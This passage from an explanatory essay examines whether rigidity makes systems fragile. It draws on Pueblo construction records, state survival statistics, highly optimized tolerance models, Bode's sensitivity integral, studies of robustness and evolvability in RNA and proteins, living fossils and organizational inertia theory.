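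Tree rings allow a finer test because they record both when building timber was cut and what the weather was like. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used them to track construction in the Southwest year by year over eight centuries. Building activity collapsed five times. It showed signs of critical slowing down before four of the five collapses, and the researchers estimated about a 0.4% probability that such a pattern would arise by chance. Climate alone does not explain the timing, since people had lived through worse harvests earlier without a transformation.

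Scheffer and colleagues found little evidence that these societies had simply become set in their ways. The swings in construction grew, which should not have happened if people had just repeated what they did the year before. In most periods, building also tended to follow the conditions for growing maize more closely over time, although the link was statistically significant in only one. Scheffer and colleagues suspect that falling harvests per person, inequality and violence wore the societies down, and that attachment to old investments then delayed a change that was already overdue.

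The exception was the final depopulation of the northern Southwest, which included Mesa Verde. It lacked the warning signs seen earlier, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute it to outside causes, including climate and pressure from other groups. The records for that period are short, so a warning sign could have gone undetected. But if Scheffer and colleagues are right, one of the two harsh endings in the 2008 comparison had important causes other than rigidity.

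### Does the risk of ending rise with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, a method for studying death rates, to hundreds of premodern states. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

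The rise in the risk of collapse with age may be partly an illusion. An earlier study of 42 empires by Samuel Arbesman found no such rise, and the physicist Tobias Wand (2024) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that historians miss many short-lived states because they leave few traces. In his model every state faces the same constant risk, so the share still alive at age *t* is exp(−λₛ*t*). The chance that a state of that age enters the records is 1 − exp(−λₚ*t*), which rises from zero towards one as *t* grows. The recorded lifespans then follow the product of the two.

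Suppose that 1,000 states each have a 50% risk of ending in any century. Then 500 end in the first century and 250 in the second. If historians know of 200 from the first group, 225 from the second and all 250 that lasted longer, the apparent risk is 30% in the first century, 47% in the second and 50% from then on. The risk seems to rise for two centuries and then level off, although it was 50% throughout.

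Wand's model fits one of the two databases used in the 2023 study almost as well as a model in which risk rises with age, and the other somewhat less well. He does not claim to have refuted the study's finding, so it remains uncertain whether states become more vulnerable as they get older.

Even if states do become more likely to end as they age, older states are not necessarily more rigid. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons for the rise in risk, but did not test whether more rigid states ended sooner than others of the same age. Their result is more relevant to the last step of the sceptical argument, which requires that the yearly danger to a regime never falls towards zero. The average danger stayed high for premodern states that had already lasted two centuries.

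It is hard to tell from the data how painful these endings were. Luke Kemp, who built one of the databases, explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that an "end" can be anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another. Some endings may have been welcome. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Kemp and his co-authors note that many premodern states were predatory, and that the fall of some left most people more prosperous.

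## Why does protection against known dangers increase exposure to unexpected ones?

Anyone with a limited budget for safety has to spend more on guarding against some dangers than others, and the neglected dangers will do great damage if they turn out to be common. Engineers can study this tradeoff mathematically. It is a narrower version of the question of whether rigidity makes societies fragile, which historians have too few well-documented collapses to settle.

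In the late 1990s the physicist Carlson and the engineer Doyle developed a theory of this trade-off called highly optimized tolerance. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they argue that when designers or natural selection tune a system to perform well despite familiar hazards, the tuning makes it very sensitive to unfamiliar hazards and to flaws in its own design.

### A forest with its firebreaks in one corner

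The main example is a toy forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees, but it cannot cross empty sites. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after the fire, and the planner wants the highest average yield.

If the planner plants at random, denser planting raises the yield at first because the trees stand in small, separate clumps. Once trees cover about 59% of a large grid, most of them join into one clump that a single spark can burn, and the yield starts to fall. A planner who leaves lines of empty sites as firebreaks can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always on the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9.

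The best layout depends on where the planner expects sparks. If they are equally likely everywhere, the firebreaks should divide the forest into patches of equal size. Carlson and Doyle instead made sparks common in one corner and rare in the opposite one. The best layout then had closely spaced firebreaks in the risky corner and large unbroken patches elsewhere. A fire in one of those patches would be huge, but the planner expects hardly any to start there.

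Now suppose sparks start to fall evenly across the whole forest. A patch of 200 trees is ten times as big as a patch of 20, so it burns ten times as often, and large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest doesn't have this weakness, because its layout has nothing to do with where sparks fall, but it loses more trees on average under the conditions the planner expected.

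The tuned forest is also vulnerable to tiny flaws. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread to the next patch. Extra firebreaks can guard against this, but they reduce the yield. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that highly evolved systems become complex mainly to be robust, and that this complexity can create new fragility. Carlson and Doyle give the example of electric power grids, whose connections and protective relays handle most faults well but can also let a small fault grow into a blackout costing billions of dollars.

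Carlson and Doyle stress that the toy forest is not a realistic model of any specific system. It shows how the trade-off can arise, but not how large it is in a real forest or power grid.

### Three dangers and one budget

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, removed the grid from the model and kept only the budget. Danger *i* strikes with probability *p*(*i*) and causes a loss *l*(*i*), which falls as the planner uses more resources *r*(*i*) against that danger. The planner tries to minimize the expected loss, Σ *p*(*i*)*l*(*i*), while keeping total resources, Σ *r*(*i*), within a fixed budget.

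Suppose a city's next disaster will be a flood with probability 0.90, a fire with probability 0.09 or an epidemic with probability 0.01. The council has a budget of 1 to divide among the three dangers, and a disaster causes a loss of 1/*r* if the council has spent *r* on protection against it. Spending slightly more on a danger with probability *p* reduces the expected loss from it by *p*/*r*² per unit of money. At the best split, this saving is the same for all three dangers, since otherwise the council could reduce the total expected loss by moving money from one to another. Spending on each danger is therefore proportional to the square root of its probability.

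| Danger | Probability | Spending | Loss if it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.90 | 0.703 | 1.4 |
| Fire | 0.09 | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| Epidemic | 0.01 | 0.074 | 13.5 |

The expected loss is about 1.8. If the council had split the budget equally, every disaster would cause a loss of 3, so the expected loss would be 3. Tuning reduces the city's expected loss by about 40%.

Now suppose a new dam upstream stops most floods and a new port brings in disease, so that floods and epidemics swap probabilities. The tuned city's expected loss rises to about 12.6, because the most likely disaster is now the one it spent least on. With an equal split, the expected loss is still 3.

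If a council can move its money from flood walls to hospitals, its loss falls back to 1.8. That is about 10.7 lower than the loss of a tuned city that cannot reallocate, and this difference is the value of adaptive capacity in this model. Compared with a city that always splits its budget equally, the gain is only about 1.2.

Tuning can still be sensible for a council that can never reallocate. The tuned budget has a lower expected loss than the equal one as long as the chance of the swap is below about 11%.

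Reallocation also has to come in time, so a system that learns only from disasters must be able to survive the first one. If the city cannot survive a loss greater than 10, the first epidemic will destroy it before the council can learn anything.

A larger budget can make up for a bad split. Doubling the budget halves every loss, so a city with about 4.2 times the budget could keep the outdated split and lose no more than 3 on average. A rich enough system, like the kingdom with the silver mines, may last a long time with its defences in the wrong places.

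### Why the losses follow a power law

The same reasoning works for any loss of the form *l* = *r*^(−β), where β measures how quickly spending reduces the loss. (Doyle and Carlson also subtract a constant, which doesn't affect the best split.)

1. At the best split, an extra unit of money must save the same expected loss wherever the planner spends it. So β*p*(*i*)*r*(*i*)^(−β−1) equals the same constant for every danger.
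2. Solving for spending gives *r*(*i*) ∝ *p*(*i*)^(1/(1+β)).
3. The loss from each danger is then *l*(*i*) ∝ *p*(*i*)^(−β/(1+β)), so rarer dangers cause larger losses.
4. Solving for probability gives *p*(*i*) ∝ *l*(*i*)^(−(1+1/β)).
5. If there are many dangers and their losses are closely spaced, the chance of a loss of at least *l* is roughly proportional to *l*^(−1/β).

This is a power law, a pattern in which very large losses are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. In the city, β is 1, so probability times the square of the loss should be the same for every danger, and it is about 1.8 for all three.

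Doyle and Carlson set β to 2 for forests because halving the distance between firebreaks doubles the length of firebreak needed per hectare and cuts the area of each patch to a quarter. The exponent 1/β is then 1/2, so fires at least 100 times as large should be a tenth as common. This prediction closely matched records of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995.

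Despite this agreement, Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody had optimized those forests, and that fires from before people intervened seem to follow much the same pattern. They suggest that natural barriers may stop a spreading fire much as firebreaks do, but call their conclusions about forests speculative. A power law in a system's losses is therefore weak evidence that the system is highly tuned.

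### Designs that avoid the largest losses

A planner who maximizes the average yield accepts occasional enormous fires, even if the probabilities are right and the firebreaks are sound. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) consider this a mistake and compare it to the classic problem of the gambler who maximizes total expected winnings and is certain to be ruined.

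Their planner is risk-averse. If a fire burns a share *s* of the forest, the planner values the outcome at (1 − *s*)^α/α. When α is 1, only the average loss matters. Lower values of α give more weight to large losses, and a negative α makes losing the whole forest infinitely bad.

In simulations on a 128-by-128 grid, the yield was 0.904 for the planner who cared only about the average, 0.900 when α was −3, and 0.888 when α was −5. Even the most cautious of these planners gave up less than 2% of the yield, while large fires became much rarer and the chance of losing everything fell to zero.

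Newman and colleagues conjecture that these designs would also cope better with leaky firebreaks and with sparks in unexpected places, because their largest patches are smaller. The city example supports this. If the council minimizes the expected square of the loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily, it spends in proportion to the cube root of each probability. The expected loss rises only from 1.8 to 1.9, while the loss in an epidemic falls from 13.5 to 7.6 and the expected loss after the swap falls from 12.6 to 7.1. Both of these reduced losses are still more than double the loss from an equal split. Newman and colleagues caution that the increase in average loss could be larger in other models.

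Competition can make it hard to keep such precautions. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated a population of up to 1,000 toy forests. Each forest had two offspring, with occasional random changes, and the forests with the best yields survived. They scored one type, the "tortoises", on average yield over every possible spark, and the other, the "hares", only on the one spark that fell in each generation. Any forest with a yield below 0.4 died.

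The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, and the extra trees gave them higher yields in most generations. They took nearly all the places open to them, and the tortoises survived only because 50 places were off limits to hares. Then a spark landed in that corner and killed almost all the hares. In runs without reserved places, one type usually disappeared early by chance. If the tortoises were left, they lasted indefinitely, but if the hares were left, they eventually died out.

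### The dispute with self-organized criticality

A rival theory explains power laws without design. In 1987 the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues proposed self-organized criticality, in which a system drifts by itself into a state where a small trigger can have effects of almost any size. If someone drops sand onto a pile one grain at a time, the pile steepens until the next grain may move a few others or start a landslide.

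The two theories explain disasters differently. In a sandpile, a landslide needs no unusual trigger and no error by a planner. In highly optimized tolerance, the worst losses come from dangers the planner thought too rare to guard against heavily. Better knowledge of the dangers would help the planner reduce those losses, but a sandpile has no layout to improve.

Doyle and Carlson argue that the fire records favour their theory. The standard forest-fire model of self-organized criticality has an exponent of about 0.15 instead of 1/2, so fires at least 100 times as large would still be about half as common. Real fires become rarer much faster than that. Doyle and Carlson also reason that rugged land should make large fires even rarer because it splits a forest into narrower pieces, whereas models of self-organized criticality predict the opposite. They find the pattern they expect in Californian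 brush fires.

But highly optimized tolerance has also had trouble matching observed exponents. Newman and colleagues solved a version of the forest model and found an exponent of 3/2, far from the 1/2 of real fires. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle trace the difference to the density of firebreaks. The exponent is 3/2 when firebreaks are dense and 1/2 when they are sparse. This reconciles the two results but makes the theory harder to refute, because it can now accommodate more than one exponent.

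The evidence counts against the simplest model of self-organized criticality as an explanation for forest fires, but most of the comparisons come from the people who developed the competing theory, highly optimized tolerance. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, is more cautious and presents highly optimized tolerance as something optimization "might" lead to.

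### Bode's integral

Feedback control has a related limit that more money cannot remove. A feedback controller measures an error and corrects it, like a person in a shower who turns the tap when the water gets too cold. If each turn of the tap takes ten seconds to have an effect, the person can still correct a slow drift in temperature. But if the water swings from hot to cold and back every twenty seconds, the extra heat arrives just as the water is turning hot again and makes the swings worse.

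Engineers measure this with the sensitivity function, *S*. At each frequency ω, |*S*| is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. The controller suppresses disturbances where |*S*| is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode described a constraint on the total:

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*j*ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. This is commonly called the "waterbed effect" (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019, *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*), because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another rise.

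Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at every frequency up to 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. If all the amplification falls within the next 20 radians per second, disturbances there must grow by an average factor of about 3.2. If the controller can spread the amplification over the next 200, the factor is only about 1.12. Slow hardware therefore amplifies some disturbances more than fast hardware has to, because it spreads the amplification over a narrower range of frequencies.

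Chen's *Principles of feedback design* explains that the equation holds only if the system is stable and its response dies away quickly enough at high frequencies, as it usually does in mechanical systems. If the system is unstable without feedback, the waterbed effect is worse, and the controller has to amplify more than it suppresses. The engineer Gunter Stein discussed such limits in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* and applied them to the X-29, an experimental aeroplane too unstable to fly without constant computer corrections.

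Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback systems, and nobody has shown that it applies to governments or companies. Even where it does apply, an engineer can sometimes get around it by blocking a disturbance before it reaches the system. The person in the shower, for instance, could install a larger hot-water tank.

### Fragile compared with what?

In the budget model, every tuned design divides the budget unequally among several dangers, so at least one of them gets less than an equal share. If that danger became certain, the tuned design would lose more than an equal split would. The proof requires only that the same spending works equally well against each danger and that more spending means a smaller loss.

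This fragility is relative to an assumed list of dangers. The equal split is safe only against those dangers. If a fourth one appears that nobody thought of, the city has spent nothing on it, whether or not it split its spending equally. The model also gives no reason to think that the probabilities will change or that the danger grows with age, as it does in a forest where dead wood piles up.

In this model, rigidity does harm only when a system is closely tuned to one set of dangers. If a city split its budget equally among the three disasters and never changed the split, its expected loss would stay at 3 however the disasters' probabilities changed. Sceptics who apply the theory to a regime therefore have to show both that its defences are specialized and that it cannot redirect them.

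Specialized defences are especially risky against an opponent who can choose where to strike. An enemy who could pick the city's next disaster would choose an epidemic and inflict a loss of 13.5 on the tuned city, compared with 3 under an equal split. Medical researchers exploit weak points of this kind when they attack tumours. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) analysed three models of how cells control their division and found that some of the fragile mechanisms were already targets in clinical cancer trials.

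## Can living things be robust and still evolve?

Living things can absorb much genetic damage, yet they have evolved into millions of species. At first sight these two facts conflict. An organism is robust to mutations, which are random changes in its genes, if most of them leave its body and behaviour unchanged. But natural selection can act only on differences between organisms, so if mutations make little difference, the lineage should have low evolvability, which is the capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can act on.

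The sceptical argument about permanent regimes assumes that whatever keeps a system the same also stops it from adapting. Biologists have tested this idea with models and experiments and found that it holds only under some conditions.

### Many genotypes, one phenotype

In *Robustness and evolvability*, the biologist Andreas Wagner (2008) proposed a solution based on the difference between a genotype (a genetic sequence) and a phenotype (the trait that the sequence produces). He studied RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape. The sequence of units is the genotype and the folded shape is the phenotype.

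Many sequences fold into the same shape. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible sequences of 12 units produce 57 shapes. Sequences that share a shape form a neutral network if a series of single mutations can turn any one of them into any other without changing the shape at any step.

Suppose a genotype is a row of four switches, each on or off, and a mutation flips one switch. There are 16 genotypes, and each has four neighbours one mutation away. The four genotypes whose first two switches are off all produce the same round shape, and each of the other 12 produces a shape of its own.

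A round individual is fairly robust because flipping either of its last two switches leaves it round. Only two of its four possible mutations produce a new shape. An individual with all four switches on has no robustness, because each of its four possible mutations produces a different new shape. Comparing single individuals, the robust one can reach half as many new shapes.

But a round population can spread across all four round genotypes, one harmless mutation at a time. Each of these genotypes is next to a different pair of new shapes, so the population can reach eight in total. The shape with every switch on has only one genotype, so a population with that shape can reach at most four.

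Wagner found both patterns in RNA sequences of 30 units, which have 90 neighbours each. Among 75,000 individual sequences, the more robust ones had fewer new shapes next to them, with a rank correlation of −0.64. He then compared 25,000 shapes, measuring each shape's robustness as the average over a sample of its sequences. The more robust shapes had more new shapes next to their networks, with a correlation of 0.55. The second correlation somewhat overstates the support for his theory, because he estimated the number of reachable shapes partly from the size of the network, and robust shapes tend to have large networks.

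His simulated populations avoid this problem. Each began as 500 identical copies of one sequence, and every generation he mutated them all and replaced any that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a very common, robust shape could reach an average of 2,118 different shapes with one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile shape. The robust populations lost fewer members to mutation, so more hidden differences built up among the survivors.

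Robustness of this kind preserves variation by making it harmless, whereas sceptics expect a rigid regime to suppress variation. A ruler who punished even differences that had no effect would keep everyone on a single round genotype, from which only two new shapes can be reached.

Having many new shapes nearby also does not necessarily make it easier to find the one needed to meet a new threat. When Wagner started from one random shape and searched blindly for another, the robustness of the starting shape made almost no difference to how long the search took. A typical search passed through 63 other shapes, so the properties of the first one soon stopped mattering.

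### When robustness slows adaptation

A small change to how the switches work removes the benefit of robustness. Suppose flipping the first switch of any round genotype produces a square, and flipping the second produces a star. Every round individual can then reach the same two shapes, so the population gains nothing by spreading out, and robustness just makes useful mutations rarer.

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), Draghi, Parsons and colleagues worked out when each case applies. In their model, a mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged with probability *q*, which measures robustness. Otherwise it produces one of the *K* phenotypes the genotype can reach, out of *P* that exist. The environment then changes so that one of the *P* phenotypes becomes the best, and they ask how long the population takes to produce it.

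The wait depends on "adaptable" individuals, which are one mutation away from the best phenotype. Robustness has two opposite effects on them:

- Harmless mutations create new adaptable individuals at a rate proportional to *qK*/*P*, which rises with robustness.
- Each adaptable individual produces the best phenotype at a rate proportional to (1 − *q*)/*K*, which falls with robustness.

If *K* is 5 and *P* is 100, a genotype has a 5% chance of being adaptable. A population in which everyone has the same genotype will probably have to wait for an adaptable individual to arise. In a population with 50 unrelated genotypes, the chance that at least one is adaptable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if *q* is close to 1, almost no mutation changes anything, so even adaptable individuals wait a long time for a useful one.

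Draghi and colleagues found that populations with intermediate robustness adapted fastest whenever *K* was smaller than *P*. The smaller the share of phenotypes within reach, the higher the best level of robustness. When *K* equalled *P*, as in the version with only squares and stars, more robustness always meant slower adaptation. The results also came closer to this pattern with larger populations and higher mutation rates, presumably because such populations already have plenty of variety.

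Draghi and colleagues estimated that a typical RNA sequence of 40 units could reach about 19 of more than 60,000 shapes. That is well within the range where some robustness helps adaptation, and their simulated RNA populations behaved as the model predicted.

A population may not evolve the level of robustness that would best prepare it for change. In *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, a 2023 modelling study, versions of a gene that gave different degrees of robustness competed in a population already well suited to its environment. The most robust version took over in all 20 runs. Selection in a stable environment can therefore favour more robustness than would be best if the environment later changed.

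Other biologists doubt that Wagner's solution applies widely. Mayer and Hansen, in *Evolvability and robustness* (2017), call his biological assumptions strict and somewhat unrealistic. They generated many random sets of rules for turning genotypes into phenotypes. Within any one set, more robust phenotypes were usually more evolvable, as Wagner had found. But the sets that produced more robustness on average also produced less evolvability. They infer that Wagner's pattern will hold among different states of one trait, but that a trait that is robust overall will be harder to change than other traits. They also expect robustness to conflict with evolvability in traits that vary by degree, such as body size. Mutation can give a folded molecule a very different shape, but if mutations barely affect an animal's size, its descendants will take a long time to become much larger.

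### Experiments on proteins

Proteins allow a direct test because biologists can evolve them in the laboratory within weeks. Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020), in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, put a yellow fluorescent protein into the bacterium *E. coli* and mutated its gene in every round. For the first four rounds, some populations faced strong selection, in which only about the brightest 20% of cells survived. Others faced weak selection, which removed only cells that had stopped glowing, and a third group faced no selection. All the populations then faced four rounds of harsh selection for a new colour, green.

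The strongly selected populations turned green first, even though the weakly selected ones had more genetic variety when the target colour changed. That extra variety might have been expected to speed up adaptation. Two mutations caused the shift to green, and neither had been more common in the strongly selected populations beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage to better protein folding. A protein has to fold correctly to work, and most mutations make folding harder. Mutations elsewhere in the protein arose about 412 times as often as the two that turned it green, so a protein that gained one of those two usually gained harmful mutations as well. Strong selection had favoured proteins that folded reliably enough to tolerate them. When the researchers randomly mutated the populations at the end of the yellow phase, cells that glowed greener than the original were 3.8 times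 as common in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as common as in the unselected ones.

Robustness helped here in a different way than Wagner described in 2008. The winning populations began the green phase with less hidden variety, but they could tolerate more harmful mutations, so useful mutations survived even alongside harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues used very high mutation rates to see evolution in a short time, and they leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at low rates.

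Researchers have since found that the source of the robustness matters. In *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability*, Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues (2022) evolved a green protein towards cyan. Cells that made a lot of the protein could tolerate badly folding versions, so folding defects accumulated and the new colour evolved less readily than in cells that made little of it, where selection against those defects was stronger.

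Spare copies of a gene were also less useful than biologists had hoped. In 1970 Susumu Ohno suggested that when a gene is duplicated, one copy can change while the other does the original job. Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis*, gave bacteria either one or two working copies of a fluorescent protein gene. In the first round, mutations stopped the glow in 74% of the cells with one copy and 59% of those with two, so the second copy did add robustness. The populations with two copies also became more diverse. But their green glow didn't improve faster once the researchers allowed for the extra protein that a second copy makes. Among the cells given two copies, 38% had a broken copy after one round and 81% after four.

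Better folding also helped in more recent work. Krasnow, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-redesigned starting points and outcomes enhance protein evolution*, used machine learning to redesign three protein-cutting enzymes from botulinum toxin for greater stability. They then evolved the redesigned and natural enzymes side by side to cut new targets, and the redesigned ones consistently ended up more active. Some had a head start, since the best redesigned version of one enzyme was already 2.8 times as efficient as the natural form at its original task. But mutations that worked in the redesigned enzymes failed when the researchers put them into the natural ones, as one would expect if the natural enzymes weren't stable enough to tolerate them.

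Stability can also hinder evolution. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* (2022) describes a virus that could infect new hosts more easily because one of its proteins was unstable. Proteins that resist heat are often stiff, and a stiff protein is less likely to fold into the unusual forms that sometimes do a new job.

### Preparing for familiar and unfamiliar changes

Evolution can also favour the ability to change. A 2026 review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to alternate between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked like a switch between the two.

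That switch would help little in a third way of living. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found the same limit in self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. Some evolved so that their mutations tended to produce forms that had worked before, which helped them readapt quickly to environments their ancestors had seen. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead.

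Draghi and Günter Wagner (2008) argue that whether selection can prepare a lineage for the future depends on how well past environments predict later ones, which is an empirical question. Results from the computer programs suggest that a lineage facing wholly new threats, like those in the third step of the sceptical argument, needs a steady supply of new variation, most of which will be harmful.

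### Conserved cores

Organisms keep some parts almost fixed while the rest varies. In *Coming to Grips with Evolvability*, Pavlicev and Wagner (2012) explain why a system needs an arrangement like this by comparing organisms to ordinary computer programs. When programmers tried to evolve software by changing its code at random, nearly every change broke it. An organism in which most genes affected most traits would have the same problem.

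The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued in *The Plausibility of Life* (2005) that a set of old, conserved processes makes change elsewhere in an organism safer. One of their examples is the growth of blood vessels. Tissue that is short of oxygen releases a chemical signal, and vessels grow towards it. Because this process responds to local conditions, it can supply a leg that a mutation has made longer without needing to change itself.

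In 2004 Marie Csete and John Doyle, a co-originator of highly optimized tolerance, described a related pattern they called a bow tie. Cells take in many kinds of food and make many kinds of molecule. They convert nearly all the food into a small set of standard molecules, the knot of the bow tie, and make nearly all their products from that set. A cell that used 10 foods to make 10 products would need 100 pathways if each pair had its own, but only 20 with a shared knot. One more pathway would then let it use an eleventh food for every product.

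The knot itself becomes very hard to change because so much depends on it. The genetic code, which cells use to translate genes into proteins, is an extreme case. It is nearly the same in all known life, and a change to it would alter thousands of proteins at once. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006), in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, note that biologists once saw the code as a frozen accident, but that it is remarkably good at limiting the harm from translation errors. Researchers have disputed whether this robustness helps or hinders the evolution of new proteins. A robust code favors small changes, which are more likely than large ones to be improvements, but a less robust code would make more kinds of change possible. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* (2024) concludes, as its title indicates, that robustness helps.

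The genetic code has stayed almost fixed for billions of years while nearly everything built with it has changed. This is probably the best natural precedent for a system that freezes one part and adapts with the others. No one had to guard the code, because the rest of the cell relied on it and organisms that changed it usually died. A regime's official goals have no such protection unless its schools, police and economy would stop working without them.

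A shared core also leaves many organisms vulnerable to the same attack. Viruses can multiply in a cell because its protein-making machinery translates their genes as readily as its own. Cyanide kills a very wide range of animals because it blocks an enzyme that they all use to get energy from oxygen. These weak points resemble those of designs tuned to expected hazards, but they are harder to fix because the organism can't easily change the part under attack.

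An organism that cannot change a core part of itself may still protect that part by changing something else. The antibiotic tetracycline stops bacteria from making proteins, and many resistant bacteria survive by pumping the drug out of the cell, which leaves their protein-making machinery unchanged. An attack on the core is deadly when it is too fast or too strong for this kind of defence to evolve.

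The conserved protein Hsp90 helps other proteins to fold and hides the effects of many mutations. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with too little working Hsp90 developed odd eyes, wings and legs, depending on which hidden mutations they carried. When the researchers bred from those flies, they could make some of the oddities persist even after Hsp90 was working normally again. So the failure of a buffer like Hsp90 can release variation when conditions are bad, though most of it will be harmful. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes strong disagreement among biologists about whether such buffers evolved for this purpose. Robustness may be a by-product of networks in which most proteins have few connections, so that losing one of these proteins matters little.

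### Living fossils

Some lineages seem to have lasted without changing. Charles Darwin called such organisms "living fossils", and the coelacanth is the most famous. Scientists thought this fish had died out in the age of the dinosaurs until one turned up off South Africa in 1938. Its lineage goes back about 410 million years, and according to *A deep dive into the coelacanth phylogeny* (2025), body forms within it have varied very little compared with those of other vertebrates.

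Coelacanths have still evolved. Didier Casane and Patrick Laurenti questioned the idea that they evolve slowly, and found no evidence for it in the genome or the body. The living species have a fatty organ that controls buoyancy and a lung that stops growing early in life and is useless in adults. *Allometric growth in the extant coelacanth lung during ontogenetic development* interprets the pair as an adaptation to deep water. The same study counts more than 130 fossil species, some of which lived in rivers and several of which had unusual bodies. *Early Mesozoic burst of morphological disparity in the slow-evolving coelacanth fish lineage* describes a cluster of strange forms from the Triassic, though it still regards the lineage as slow-evolving overall.

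Genes and bodies can also change at different speeds. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Methods for Detecting Correlated Rates* reviews the measurements. Horseshoe crabs look much like their ancient relatives, but DNA from their mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, has evolved only a little more slowly than that of scorpions and brine shrimp. In the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand, one stretch of this DNA evolves remarkably fast. Yet hundreds of protein-coding genes have evolved slowly in the tuatara, the coelacanth and the nautilus.

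Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of genes. *Distinguishing Evolutionary Conservation from Derivedness* points out that studies finding slowly evolving genomes tend to compare genes that all the species share, which leaves out the genes most likely to have changed. The dates are uncertain too. DNA estimates put the splits among the oldest branches of ray-finned fish 100 to 150 million years before the earliest clear fossils. *Genomic Distortion of Jawed Vertebrate Phylogeny* (2026) suggests that very uneven rates of genetic change may be one reason.

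Gars, long-snouted freshwater fish from North and Central America, are a stronger case of slow change. *Phylogenomic analysis of the bowfin (Amia calva) reveals unrecognized species diversity* reports that the protein-coding genes of gars and their relative the bowfin evolve slowly, although it also found more species of bowfin than biologists had recognized. The longnose gar and the alligator gar diverged more than 100 million years ago, yet *A chromosome-level genome assembly of longnose gar, Lepisosteus osseus* reports that the two can still interbreed.

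The living coelacanths may have survived because the deep sea changes less than rivers and coasts do, so they met few new threats and didn't need much adaptive capacity. A wide range may also have helped these lineages survive, since a local disaster cannot kill off a species that lives in many places. *The first late cretaceous mawsoniid coelacanth (Sarcopterygii*) notes that gars and bowfins once lived across a much larger area than they do today. But the same study describes *Mawsonia*, a coelacanth genus that also changed slowly, lasted a very long time and spread across several continents, yet is now extinct.

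Slow-changing lineages that died out are easy to overlook, because only the survivors become known as living fossils. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 slow-changing lineages survive to the present, along with 30 out of 1,000 fast-changing ones. The ten slow survivors would look like proof that staying the same is a good strategy, even though the fast-changing lineages were three times as likely to survive. The fast-changing survivors would also attract less attention, because they no longer look like their ancestors. Birds, for example, are living dinosaurs, but people rarely cite them as a lineage that has lasted.

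## Why do long-lasting organizations become hard to change?

Organizations, like organisms, have some parts that rarely change. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman attributed this to selection, arguing that the organizations that survive tend to be those that are hard to change. Their structural inertia theory implies that rigidity helped many old institutions last, which counts against the argument that rigidity makes institutions break.

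### Inertia as a result of selection

Hannan and Freeman's argument has four steps.

1. Customers, investors and members favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do.
2. An organization can do both only if it reproduces its structure faithfully from day to day, through formal goals and standard routines.
3. The same goals and routines resist change, and members defend them because their own positions depend on them. (Organized interests may slow down whole societies in a similar way.)
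4. Organizations with less faithful routines fail more often, so most of the survivors are hard to change.

People often value reliability above efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle. In June 1961 it sent an extra aircraft for a single passenger, and the publicity was worth more than the cost of the flight. Accountability matters most when mistakes are dangerous. A hospital must be able to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, even if the patient dies.

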